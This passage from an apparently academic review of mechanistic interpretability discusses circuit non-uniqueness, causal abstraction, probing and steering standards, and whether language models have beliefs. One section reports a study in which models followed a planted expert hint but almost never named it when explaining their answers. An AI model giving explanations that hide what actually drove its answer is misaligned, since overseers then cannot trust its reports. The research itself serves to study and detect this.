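Some of the interpretations counted in these totals differ in ways that hardly matter. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit. In some, a first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1), and in others the same neuron computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). The neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. Splitting this range at −0.003 gives NAND, and splitting it at 0.321 gives NOR. Allowing the neuron three values would remove the need to choose between NAND and NOR.

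Other interpretations on the list differ only in the output gate. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the values of the two second-layer neurons. In one interpretation the output is "not $P$", and in another it is "$Q$ and not $P$". These disagree only when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which no input to this circuit produces. A researcher could decide between them by setting both neurons to 0. But some of the differences are real, because two different neurons in the same network can each serve as the location of "A or B" in one algorithm, and no relabelling turns one into the other.

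### When several pathways suffice

A test can also leave several explanations because the network has several pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes $A$ and $B$, then outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher removes either node by setting it to 0, the other still produces the right answer. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ therefore all reproduce the network's output perfectly. The smallest are $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

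This is *overdetermination*, where more than one pathway is sufficient for the output. Collecting more evidence would not reduce the two pathways to one. A researcher who reports that the mechanism runs through $A$ has left out the other pathway.

More interventions can reveal the whole mechanism. When $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 makes the network output 1. The circuit $\{B\}$ ignores $A$ and wrongly predicts 0, which rules it out. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, and only $\{A,B\}$ predicts every result. If one candidate is exactly right, further interventions can only rule out the others. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but a large network may use a pathway only in some contexts, as GPT-2 does with its backup components, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will expose it.

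### Do language models have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Researchers have since tested this for circuits.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models questions that combine two facts, such as one that links the Eiffel Tower to France and France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer in this example is "France". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the simpler question's answer to the correct one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common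 each changed the preference on its own.

That need not mean there are two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and addition alone can produce separate sufficient subsets. Suppose "Paris" leads "France" by 3 points in the model's scores and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.6. Any six neurons can then reverse it, so the group splits into two sufficient halves, even though all 12 contribute to one total. If the lead is 5 points, reversing it takes nine neurons, and 12 neurons are too few to form two separate sets of nine. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls the comparison exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

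In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, which reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%. Yet an interchange intervention, which replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, made almost no difference, because these neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model needs them to answer, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry the identity of the capital. Unlike an interchange intervention, setting neurons to zero does not detect this difference.

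Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found many circuits that seem to do the same thing. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the next token after A B C D … A B C should be D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training text and extracted 75 circuits with a program that deletes connections when doing so has little effect. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from rare and common tokens were also interchangeable.

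Makou and colleagues conclude that the program samples from an equivalence class of circuits that carry out the same computation. To check that their method could find a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of these transformers used different components for each rule, and found that the method distinguished the two.

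Their conclusion may not apply to every set of circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested combinations of seven choices that researchers make when extracting and evaluating circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, partly because the number of possible circuits grows quickly with the size of the network. For example, 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets. If a researcher can distinguish only 1,000 effect sizes, at least five subsets must have effects that look the same size.

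So circuits are not unique in language models either, at least in the small ones tested. Méloux and colleagues also counted the algorithms that align with a network for XOR, but these studies did not do this for language models. Counting algorithms would matter more for latent variables than counting circuits, because two circuits can carry the same variable, while two algorithms may have different variables.

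### When the mapping does the work

A sufficiently flexible mapping can make even a false hypothesis pass. Suppose a network adds $a$ and $b$ first, has activations $h = (a+b,\ c,\ 0.001a)$ and outputs $h_1 + h_2$. The third activation is a faint trace of $a$ with no effect on the output. Now take the false hypothesis that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first, and the mapping

$$z_1 = 1000h_3 = a, \qquad z_2 = h_1 + h_2 - 1000h_3 = b + c, \qquad z_3 = h_2 = c.$$

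On the base $(1,2,4)$, the new coordinates are $(1,6,4)$. The source $(4,5,2)$ has 7 as its middle coordinate, which replaces the 6. Converting $(1,7,4)$ back gives $h_2 = 4$ and $h_1 = 1 + 7 - 4 = 4$, so the network outputs 8, as the false hypothesis predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, because the mapping recovers $a$ from the trace, does the arithmetic that the hypothesis requires, and puts the result where the network uses it.

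Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the mapping can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
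- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

In the example, the false hypothesis passes only if the second assumption holds. Without the trace of $a$, the activations would be only $(a+b, c)$. No function can recover $a$ from these, so the false hypothesis would fail. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely preserves all information about its input, if one ignores rounding.

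They also trained different kinds of mappings, from single neurons through rotations to invertible neural networks. In one experiment, they gave Pythia models the name-completion task used in the patching experiments on GPT-2. The hypothesised algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses that order to pick the name. With a flexible mapping, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and the mapping must have learned much of the task itself. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

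Rotations gave much more sensible results, with IIA roughly following the model's own accuracy and coming close to perfect only after full training. In the adding example, a rotation cannot make the false hypothesis pass, because it preserves lengths and so cannot magnify the trace a thousandfold. Restricting the test to rotations makes it informative, but also assumes that the network encodes its variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways, and say they cannot formally justify their own inclination towards the linear assumption. IIA with rotations also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that rotations too can learn part of the task.

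Researchers can also test a mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names that it had not seen in training, IIA was low. In their other experiments, flexible mappings worked on new inputs even with random networks, so a random selection of test inputs is not a strict enough test. Researchers can also train the same kind of mapping on randomised networks, as they do with probes, and measure how much better the mapping does on the trained network.

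However, restricting the mapping does not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings by assigning variables to groups of neurons, without using a learned rotation or anything more flexible.

### Stricter tests and compatible descriptions

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter form of causal abstraction would exclude some of these candidates. IIA only tests the parts of the network that the mapping uses. The full theory requires the high-level model to account for all of the network's states, and a researcher must give a causal justification for leaving out any component. In the network with two pathways, adding a few interventions provably leaves only one explanation. The breakdown of the entailment variable shows experimentally that a closer test can change the interpretation of a perfect alignment. But Méloux and colleagues do not test how many of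 their explanations the stricter requirements would exclude, and choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. More swaps would not help if the mapping were unrestricted, because the theorem of Sutter and colleagues already covers swaps of several variables at once.

Another reply is that explanations at different levels need not conflict. A description of a network's neurons and a description of the algorithm they carry out can both be correct. Méloux and colleagues agree, but they fixed the goal and the type of explanation in advance so that their alternatives would conflict. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

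That criterion is too broad. In the network that adds three numbers in one step, "$a+b$, then $c$" and "$b+c$, then $a$" are different algorithms, but both are coarse descriptions of the same addition, and each correctly predicts the result of every swap that its mapping describes. Similarly, the NAND and NOR interpretations are two ways of dividing one neuron's range. The circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, however, do conflict, because they predict different outputs when a researcher sets $A$ to 1 and leaves $X$ at 0.

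No experiment can test the general claim that levels are compatible, because that claim concerns what should count as a conflict. But researchers can compare particular pairs of explanations by looking for an intervention on which their predictions differ. Makou and colleagues did something close to this when they ran circuits from one frequency band on the others. Such interventions are worth looking for even if a useful explanation need not be unique, because the choice between two explanations matters in practice when they predict different results for a planned change to the network.

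## What must be shown before a claim about an internal variable holds?

Probes, steering vectors and interchange interventions can all give good results even when the claim they are meant to support is false. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 propose rules for when such results justify a claim about a network's mechanism. The papers agree that decoding a quantity doesn't show that the network uses it, and that researchers should state exactly what they are claiming. They differ on how much evidence is enough, and none of their proposals has become a common standard. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that there is still no general logic for getting from results to claims about mechanisms.

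### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the *causal ladder*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three rungs. The lowest is association. In their example, $h$ is a model's activations at some layer, and $y$ is 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies. If

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y),$$

the activations carry information about refusal, and a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The middle rung is intervention. A researcher overwrites the activations with chosen values $\tilde h$, written $\text{do}(h := \tilde h)$, and checks whether

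$$p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y).$$

If so, this change affects refusal on the prompts tested. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns a single event. For example, if a user has tricked the model into answering a harmful request, the counterfactual question is which change in the activations would have made the model refuse that request.

Evidence on one rung does not settle questions on the next. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 200 requests, and refuses 140 of them when a researcher raises some activation. The change may have turned 60 compliant replies into refusals, or it may have turned 90 compliant replies into refusals and 30 refusals into compliant replies. Both give the same total, so we cannot tell from it what the change did to a particular request.

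Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability researchers can rarely answer counterfactual questions, because these require a model of what stays fixed when the activations change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead treats a network and its input distribution as already a complete causal model. This seems right for claims about specified activations, because a researcher can rerun a prompt with the same random numbers for picking tokens and change only the activation. Running all 200 requests with and without the change would show which replies it affected. The problem Joshi and colleagues describe remains for a variable like formality, because someone has to decide which activations should change with it and which should stay the same.

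### Stating the claim

Besides the rung, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name three things. For a claim about formality, these might be:

- The *estimand*, the exact quantity that the study sets out to determine. It could be the average change in contractions per 100 words when the variable $g(h)$ rises by one unit while the model writes emails.
- The *intervention class*, the set of changes that the researcher can make. It could consist of adding one direction at layer 12, at strengths from −2 to 2.
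- The *equivalence class*, the set of hypotheses that the results cannot tell apart. It could contain every direction that changes the number of contractions by the same amount.

The results would identify this estimand but not the direction that the network uses. Using a wider class of interventions, or taking more measurements of each reply, might separate some of the directions.

The name of a variable also depends on the texts used to find it. Joshi and colleagues describe a direction that separates honest from dishonest texts. If the honest texts are also the formal ones, "formality" fits the direction just as well. They suggest reporting the set of texts along with the name, and testing the name on sets in which honesty and formality don't coincide.

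*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar demand in a more general form. It treats an explanation as a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers choose the questions $q$ and the weight $\mu(q)$ of each one, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

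$$L(e) = \sum_q \mu(q)\, D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big).$$

The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. If several share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them, because the questions give no basis for choosing among them.

In the earlier network with two sufficient pathways, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all have an error of 0 if every question is about ordinary runs. Suppose we add questions about runs with $A$ set to 1 and runs with $B$ set to 1, each with a weight of 0.25, and ordinary runs keep the remaining 0.5. Suppose also that the input $X$ is 0 half the time. The circuit $\{A\}$ is wrong when $B$ is set to 1 and $X$ is 0, so its error is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The circuit $\{B\}$ has the same error, and only $\{A,B\}$ still has an error of 0. As long as some explanation is correct on every question,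 adding questions can remove rivals but cannot create new ones.

Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of this framework. It equals $1 - L$ when the questions are interchange interventions with equal weights and each answer is either right or wrong. Probe accuracy is another special case, in which the questions involve no interventions.

The paper also separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

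- Estimation error, as when a new sample of texts gives a different formality direction.
- Misspecification, as when the researcher considers only linear functions of the activations and none of them tracks formality well.
- Non-identifiability, as when formality and politeness fit no better than carefulness and friendliness.
- A mismatch between what the researcher measured and what they claim, as when they report a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses formality.

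More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, and comparison with randomised networks exposes many mismatches. Neither removes non-identifiability, which is described in the paper as the deepest problem. The framework does not stop researchers from choosing questions and candidates that favour the explanation they prefer. Under the framework, they should report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

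### How published claims are worded

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often papers word claims more strongly than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. For methods, probing counted as association, while patching and steering counted as intervention. For wording, "predicts" counted as association and "mediates" as intervention, while "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" counted as the top rung.

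Of the 185 scored claims, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than their method, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. The share falls to 47.0% if we excuse the 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the".

These figures depend heavily on the classifier. When seven language models classified the same claims with the same instructions, the share they classified as overstated ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, classified 41.9% as overstated with a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original session with human oversight. Agreement about the wording was also below the level the researchers had set in advance. Hedges did not affect a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how easily readers could misunderstand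 the papers, and say it is not evidence against the papers' findings.

The study's materials are inconsistent about what the words mean. Its instructions to the language models put "encodes" on the top rung, but its checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. A researcher who trained a probe, followed the checklist and wrote "encodes" would be two rungs too high by the study's own scoring. The instructions rank interchange interventions lower than the checklist does, as interventions rather than counterfactuals. It is safer to say what the researcher changed and what happened than to rely on a verb.

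### Disclosing assumptions

Careful wording does not help if a claim rests on an unstated assumption. Identifying a mechanism by patching requires the assumption about dormant pathways discussed earlier and, as Lin and Liu point out, the assumption that the proposed circuit includes every pathway that matters. A large patching effect does not test either assumption.

Lin and Liu checked ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section listing its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight wholly or partly substituted a good score on some measure for an argument that the evidence identified the mechanism. A single coder made these judgements, and the ten papers were not a random sample.

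Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. This adds almost nothing to the first result, because they read only the titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and could hardly have found a section in the main text. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26).

Lin and Liu make five demands of researchers:

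1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy by which the evidence is supposed to identify that cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or state what finding would count against it.
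5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

The proposal follows economics, where researchers still argue about causes but expect each other to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Lin and Liu don't require any particular theory of causation, and they exempt papers that make no causal claims. They acknowledge that researchers might fill the new section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to look out for it. An author can meet the fourth demand without running any tests, by stating what would count against each assumption. Disclosure helps others find a claim's weak point, but a fully disclosed claim can still be false.

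### A control for each variable

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a positive result must beat a control designed for the particular variable. The study examines whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had favoured a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when explaining their answers, three of the four models tested gave the expert as the reason on at most 1.8% of questions, and the fourth did so on 6.4%. The transcript would look the same whether a model ignored the expert's opinion when writing the explanation or used it without mentioning it.

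Eftekharizadeh therefore changed the activations that seemed to carry the expert's choice and measured the effect on the explanation. Almost any change to the activations may have some effect, so the relevant quantity is

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of an intervention on the variable $C$, which in this case is the option the expert named. $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of a control intervention that is as similar as possible but carries no information about $C$.

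The result can depend on the control. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the expert's choice with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Changing the activations along it had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for the expert's choice and fitted another direction with the same procedure. This direction should have nothing to do with the expert's choice, but it produced 61–76% of the original effect. For example, if the effects were 0.50 for the original direction, 0.10 for the random one and 0.35 for the scrambled one, the specificity would be 0.40 with the random control but only 0.15 with the scrambled one.

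Eftekharizadeh tried three kinds of evidence in the three main models, and none passed its control. The fourth model passed on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh reports two alternative explanations for that result. The edits being compared differed in size, and changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

To avoid searching for a good result, researchers must also choose the layer before they see the effect of intervening there, and they must use the final test data only once. Trying every layer and reporting the one where the intervention worked does not test a prediction.

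Under this standard, passing a control is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. Failing one means only that the claim is "not established", because the network might carry the variable in another layer or in a form that the intervention doesn't reach. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. That requirement is compatible with this standard if the claim is specific enough. A precise experiment can refute the claim that a given direction at layer 12 controls the explanation, but not the broader claim that something in the network does.

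### What a variable does, and what to call it

Even a specific causal effect doesn't show what the variable does. Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches as an example. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden effect comes from disturbing other regions further along, so it doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song. Networks can also compensate for damage, as GPT-2 does with its backup components. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what operation a component performs, and to predict which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

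Hu and colleagues also treat the choice between neurons, directions and circuits as a hypothesis. A researcher who starts with a single direction may find in later experiments that only a larger subspace is stable, and then have to revise the original claim. For this reason, they describe their principles as a cycle and warn against using them as a fixed checklist.

Lee and colleagues show why new inputs matter when naming an internal variable. A model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender. Suppose that in its training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a certain neuron causes the model to choose the masculine article "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model picks a gender by profession and is arguably biased, or it might respond to men, which would mean the model only marks a gender the sentence has already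 given. Sentences like those in the training text fit both explanations, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, or a doctor who is not a man, could distinguish them.

### Seven tests

One can combine these proposals into a sequence of tests:

1. Define the variable as a function $z = g(h)$ at a stated layer and token, and state the estimand and the main rival hypotheses.
2. Show that the variable is easier to decode from the trained network than from randomised versions of it.
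3. Raise and lower the variable, and compare the effects with predictions made in advance and with the effects of a control for that variable.
4. Check that quantities unrelated to the variable stay the same.
5. For each serious rival, find an intervention on which it predicts a different result, and carry it out.
6. Repeat the search with other random seeds and with a different method.
7. Repeat the interventions on kinds of input that played no part in the search.

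The second test takes little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 randomised networks are enough for a result at the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible $p$ is then $1/21$, or 0.048. Failing this test also matters less than failing any of the others, for the reason given in the discussion of probes.

Hu and colleagues would let a researcher who fails any test return to the first one with a new definition. That is reasonable, but each return needs fresh test data. Otherwise the researcher could keep redefining the variable until a definition passed by chance, a kind of search that Eftekharizadeh's rules are meant to prevent. Passing all seven tests would still leave a class of equivalent explanations, because the search for rivals covers only those that someone has thought of. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for some very small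 networks.

### An illustration: testing a degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder's degree of belief suits these tests well because the fitted response functions already predict how the answers should change when the belief changes. The following experiment is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. An open model writes passages of reasoning about whether a patient has kidney disease, without stating a probability. For each passage, the model answers the sixteen questions separately, each as a continuation of that passage, and the researcher fits a belief $z$ to the answers.

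The claim is that at a certain layer, at the last token of the passage, a weighted sum of the activations $g(h) = w^\top h + b$ equals $\operatorname{logit}(z)$, and that the model uses this quantity to answer all sixteen questions. The model has not yet read any of the questions at this token, so a single edit there precedes all sixteen answers. But later tokens can also draw on the activations of earlier tokens in the passage, so the researcher may have to edit the whole passage. They should decide which tokens to edit using separate data before the real test.

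In the decoding test, a probe could predict belief from age and blood pressure alone, because both are in the prompt. The researcher can avoid this by comparing twenty passages about the same patient, so that the patient's details stay constant while the belief varies. If a probe predicts which passages lead to a higher belief better than the same probe does on randomised networks, its predictions depend on more than the patient's details and the words of the passage.

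The interventions then test the response functions. Take the two yes-or-no questions used earlier to explain the fit, one with $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 2$ and the other with $\alpha = -5$ and $\beta = 10$. At a belief of 0.62, which has a logit of 0.5, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no to either. If the researcher lowers or raises $g(h)$ by 0.2, the fit predicts these values:

| Value of $g(h)$ | Average stated probability | Chance of yes, $\beta = 2$ | Chance of yes, $\beta = 10$ |
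|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The researcher fixes all these numbers before editing the activations. If the answers shift by about these amounts both ways, and equally large edits along a direction fitted to shuffled beliefs have much smaller effects, the claim has strong support. If the answers shift the right way but by the wrong amounts, the tested direction affects them but doesn't play the role the claim assigns to it.

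The answers that should stay the same need to be chosen carefully. An edit to the belief about kidney disease shouldn't change the model's report of the patient's age or its estimate of whether he has hay fever. It should change some other answers, such as whether a test of his kidney function is likely to be abnormal. If the edit changed only the sixteen questions' answers used in the fit, that would be a reason to doubt the claim.

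Several other explanations predict the same results for most of the sixteen questions. The direction might make the model more inclined to say yes. To test this, the researcher can ask whether it is safe to skip screening. A stronger belief in the disease should make a yes less likely, while a general inclination to say yes should make it more likely. The direction might also represent how bad it would be to miss a case. Raising such a variable would lead to more screening but should not change the stated probabilities. Or the network may not form a belief by the end of the passage, and instead work out each answer separately after reading the question. An edit at the end of the passage might then change the screening answer without changing any of the bets.

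To check stability, the researcher could use distributed alignment search to learn a second direction from only half of the questions. The two directions can differ, but edits along them should have the same effects on the remaining questions. If each new seed gives a different direction within one small subspace, the researcher should report the subspace.

New patients and new wordings are enough to test a claim about kidney disease, but a claim about degrees of belief in general must also be tested on other topics, such as Smolin and Wilder's werewolf games and survey experiments. If the same $g$ also passes those tests, it may represent the model's belief in whatever event is under discussion. If it works only for patients, "medical risk" is a better name for it.

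Suppose instead that the edits leave all sixteen answers unchanged, in an experiment precise enough to detect the predicted shifts. This refutes the claim about this function at this layer, though the network may encode a belief elsewhere. To show that there is no common belief, researchers would need positive evidence of a different mechanism. For example, they might find that one set of activations controls the screening answer and another controls the bets, that changing one set doesn't affect what the other controls, and that together they account for the model's answers. The fitted belief would still predict those answers as well as before, but it would not be an internal variable.

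## When is a behavioural description enough?

Suppose that, as just described, one mechanism in the kidney disease experiment produced the screening answers and another produced the bets, but a fitted belief still predicted both. Some philosophers would still say the model had a belief about the patient. Others would say it never had one, and many engineers would not care as long as the predictions held. These groups disagree partly about what a belief is and partly about what a description of a model is for.

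### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

*Interpretationism* is the view that having a belief consists in behaving in a way that the belief makes sense of. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whose definition Smolin and Wilder quote, say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The view goes back to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote in 1981, as quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that any system whose behaviour one can predict well in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, no further hidden fact is needed to make the belief real.

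In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to a puzzle about names. A language model can invent a name for something new and keep using it for that thing. If the model only passed on human text, as a photocopier does, it would be hard to explain why the new name refers to anything, whereas an intention to refer would explain it. Interpretationists can attribute that intention on the basis of a pattern in the whole system's behaviour, without finding a neuron that carries it.

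"Well enough" needs a standard, and Dennett took one from data compression in his 1991 article *Real Patterns*. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a plain list, even after one adds corrections for the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them yes. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. If a description gets a share $p$ of the answers wrong, the corrections take about

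$$1000\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits. Suppose that writing down the model's supposed beliefs takes 100 bits. If they predict 90% of the answers, the corrections take 469 bits and the total is 569, so the pattern is real. If they predict only 60%, the corrections take 971 bits and the total of 1,071 is longer than the list. This standard also rules out the trick of storing thirteen answers in the digits of one number, since that number is as long as the list of answers.

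Critics object that interpretationism attributes beliefs to thermostats. A commenter under *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, replies that almost nobody who talks about a thermostat this way starts to expect long-term planning from it. Another reply is based on compression. The rule "the switch closes below 19 degrees" predicts everything the thermostat does and is at least as short as a description that uses belief, so the belief adds nothing. Similarly, a formula based on age, blood pressure and diabetes might predict a language model's answers about kidney disease as well as a belief does. But that formula would be useless for werewolf games, whereas Smolin and Wilder could carry their response functions over from one domain to another.

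Interpretationists need not attribute every human attitude to language models. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately chose the theory most favourable to the models and still concluded that they have only a limited range of mental states.

One drawback of interpretationism, which Dennett accepted, is that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, and there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Suppose a model says that a disease is 40% likely but bets as if it were 30% likely. One observer might say that the model believes 40% and demands better odds than it needs. Another might say that it believes 30% and overstates its probabilities by ten points. If both descriptions predict every answer equally well, an interpretationist has no reason to choose between them, while someone who thinks beliefs are internal states would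 look inside the network.

### Real without being local

Temperature is a good precedent for relying on a coarse description. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures it works between. Later physicists gave the formula, $1 - T_c/T_h$, where $T_c$ and $T_h$ are the colder and hotter temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 300 and 400 kelvin can convert at most 25% of the heat it absorbs into work, whether it runs on steam or air. Carnot's description was reliable even though he was wrong about the mechanism, treating heat as an invisible fluid.

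Temperature is also real, though no single molecule in a gas has one, because it depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion. A model's belief might similarly be an average over thousands of activations that later layers use as a whole. It would then be an internal variable even though no single neuron carries it. Alternatively, separate pathways might produce the sixteen answers, in which case the belief would not be an internal variable. It would still be true of the network that its answers rise and fall together and that a new symptom would shift them all.

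Failing to find a belief in a model's activations doesn't refute a behavioural description that attributes the belief to the model. The description predicts the model's answers, so wrong predictions count against it. The search tests a separate claim, that later layers use a particular function of the activations. The belief may even lie outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions and keep a written record of events. If a belief has to be a stored representation, the best candidate in such an agent is a sentence in that record.

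However, the behavioural variables fitted to language models have much less support than temperature had. Different kinds of thermometer agreed closely, and the same laws held for many substances. By contrast, the ranking of language models in Plisiecki and colleagues' questionnaires changed considerably with the prompt. The history of temperature also shows what a mechanism can add. Molecular theory explained that the simple gas law fails at high pressure because molecules take up space and attract each other. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used the same theory to make the surprising prediction that a gas's viscosity hardly depends on its density, which experiments later confirmed.

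### What realists ask for

Realists about explanation want this kind of gain for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- It is *model-level*: it explains the network itself, not the program around it that picks tokens or runs tools.
- It is *ontic*: it refers to real entities in the network. They contrast this with an *epistemic* explanation, which may help people predict behaviour but need not correspond to anything real.
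- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it traces the steps from input to output without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

Smolin and Wilder's fitted belief is falsifiable but does not meet the other three criteria in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. It describes replies that include sampled reasoning, refers to no entity in the network and leaves out every step between prompt and answer. The definition separates one kind of research from others, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't conclude that descriptions outside it are useless.

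They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. A *behaviourally* faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An *explanatorily* faithful one also predicts intermediate values at each layer that closely match the network's activations there.

The difference matters because systems that agree on every tested input can differ on new ones. Smolin and Wilder's bets used only four values of $r$, the number of points to be won: 2, 4, 9 and 19. One network might calculate the threshold $1/(r+1)$ for any bet, while another might have memorised the four thresholds and use the one for the nearest value of $r$. The two would give the same answers about every patient in the study. But for a bet that wins 6 points, the first network's threshold would be 1/7, or 14.3%, while the second would use the threshold for 4 points, which is 20%. If both put the probability of disease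 at 17%, the first would accept the bet and the second would refuse it. Someone who knew the two mechanisms could predict this without offering the bet.

A researcher could distinguish the networks by their behaviour by offering a bet with $r = 6$, but only because we already know where they differ. Behavioural tests cannot cover every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. However, a mechanism that researchers find on tested inputs may not operate on new ones either, as the backup components in GPT-2 showed. Knowing the mechanism helps to predict where behaviour will change, but researchers still have to generalise from a sample.

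Behaviour can reveal something about the inside of a network. No network could store a separate entry for every possible text, so a model that responds well to a wide range of new texts must have learned some general structure. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that representations drive at least some of these models' behaviour, so the models don't rely only on memorised text and a kind of table look-up. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism. Behaviour alone cannot show that a particular state plays this causal role.

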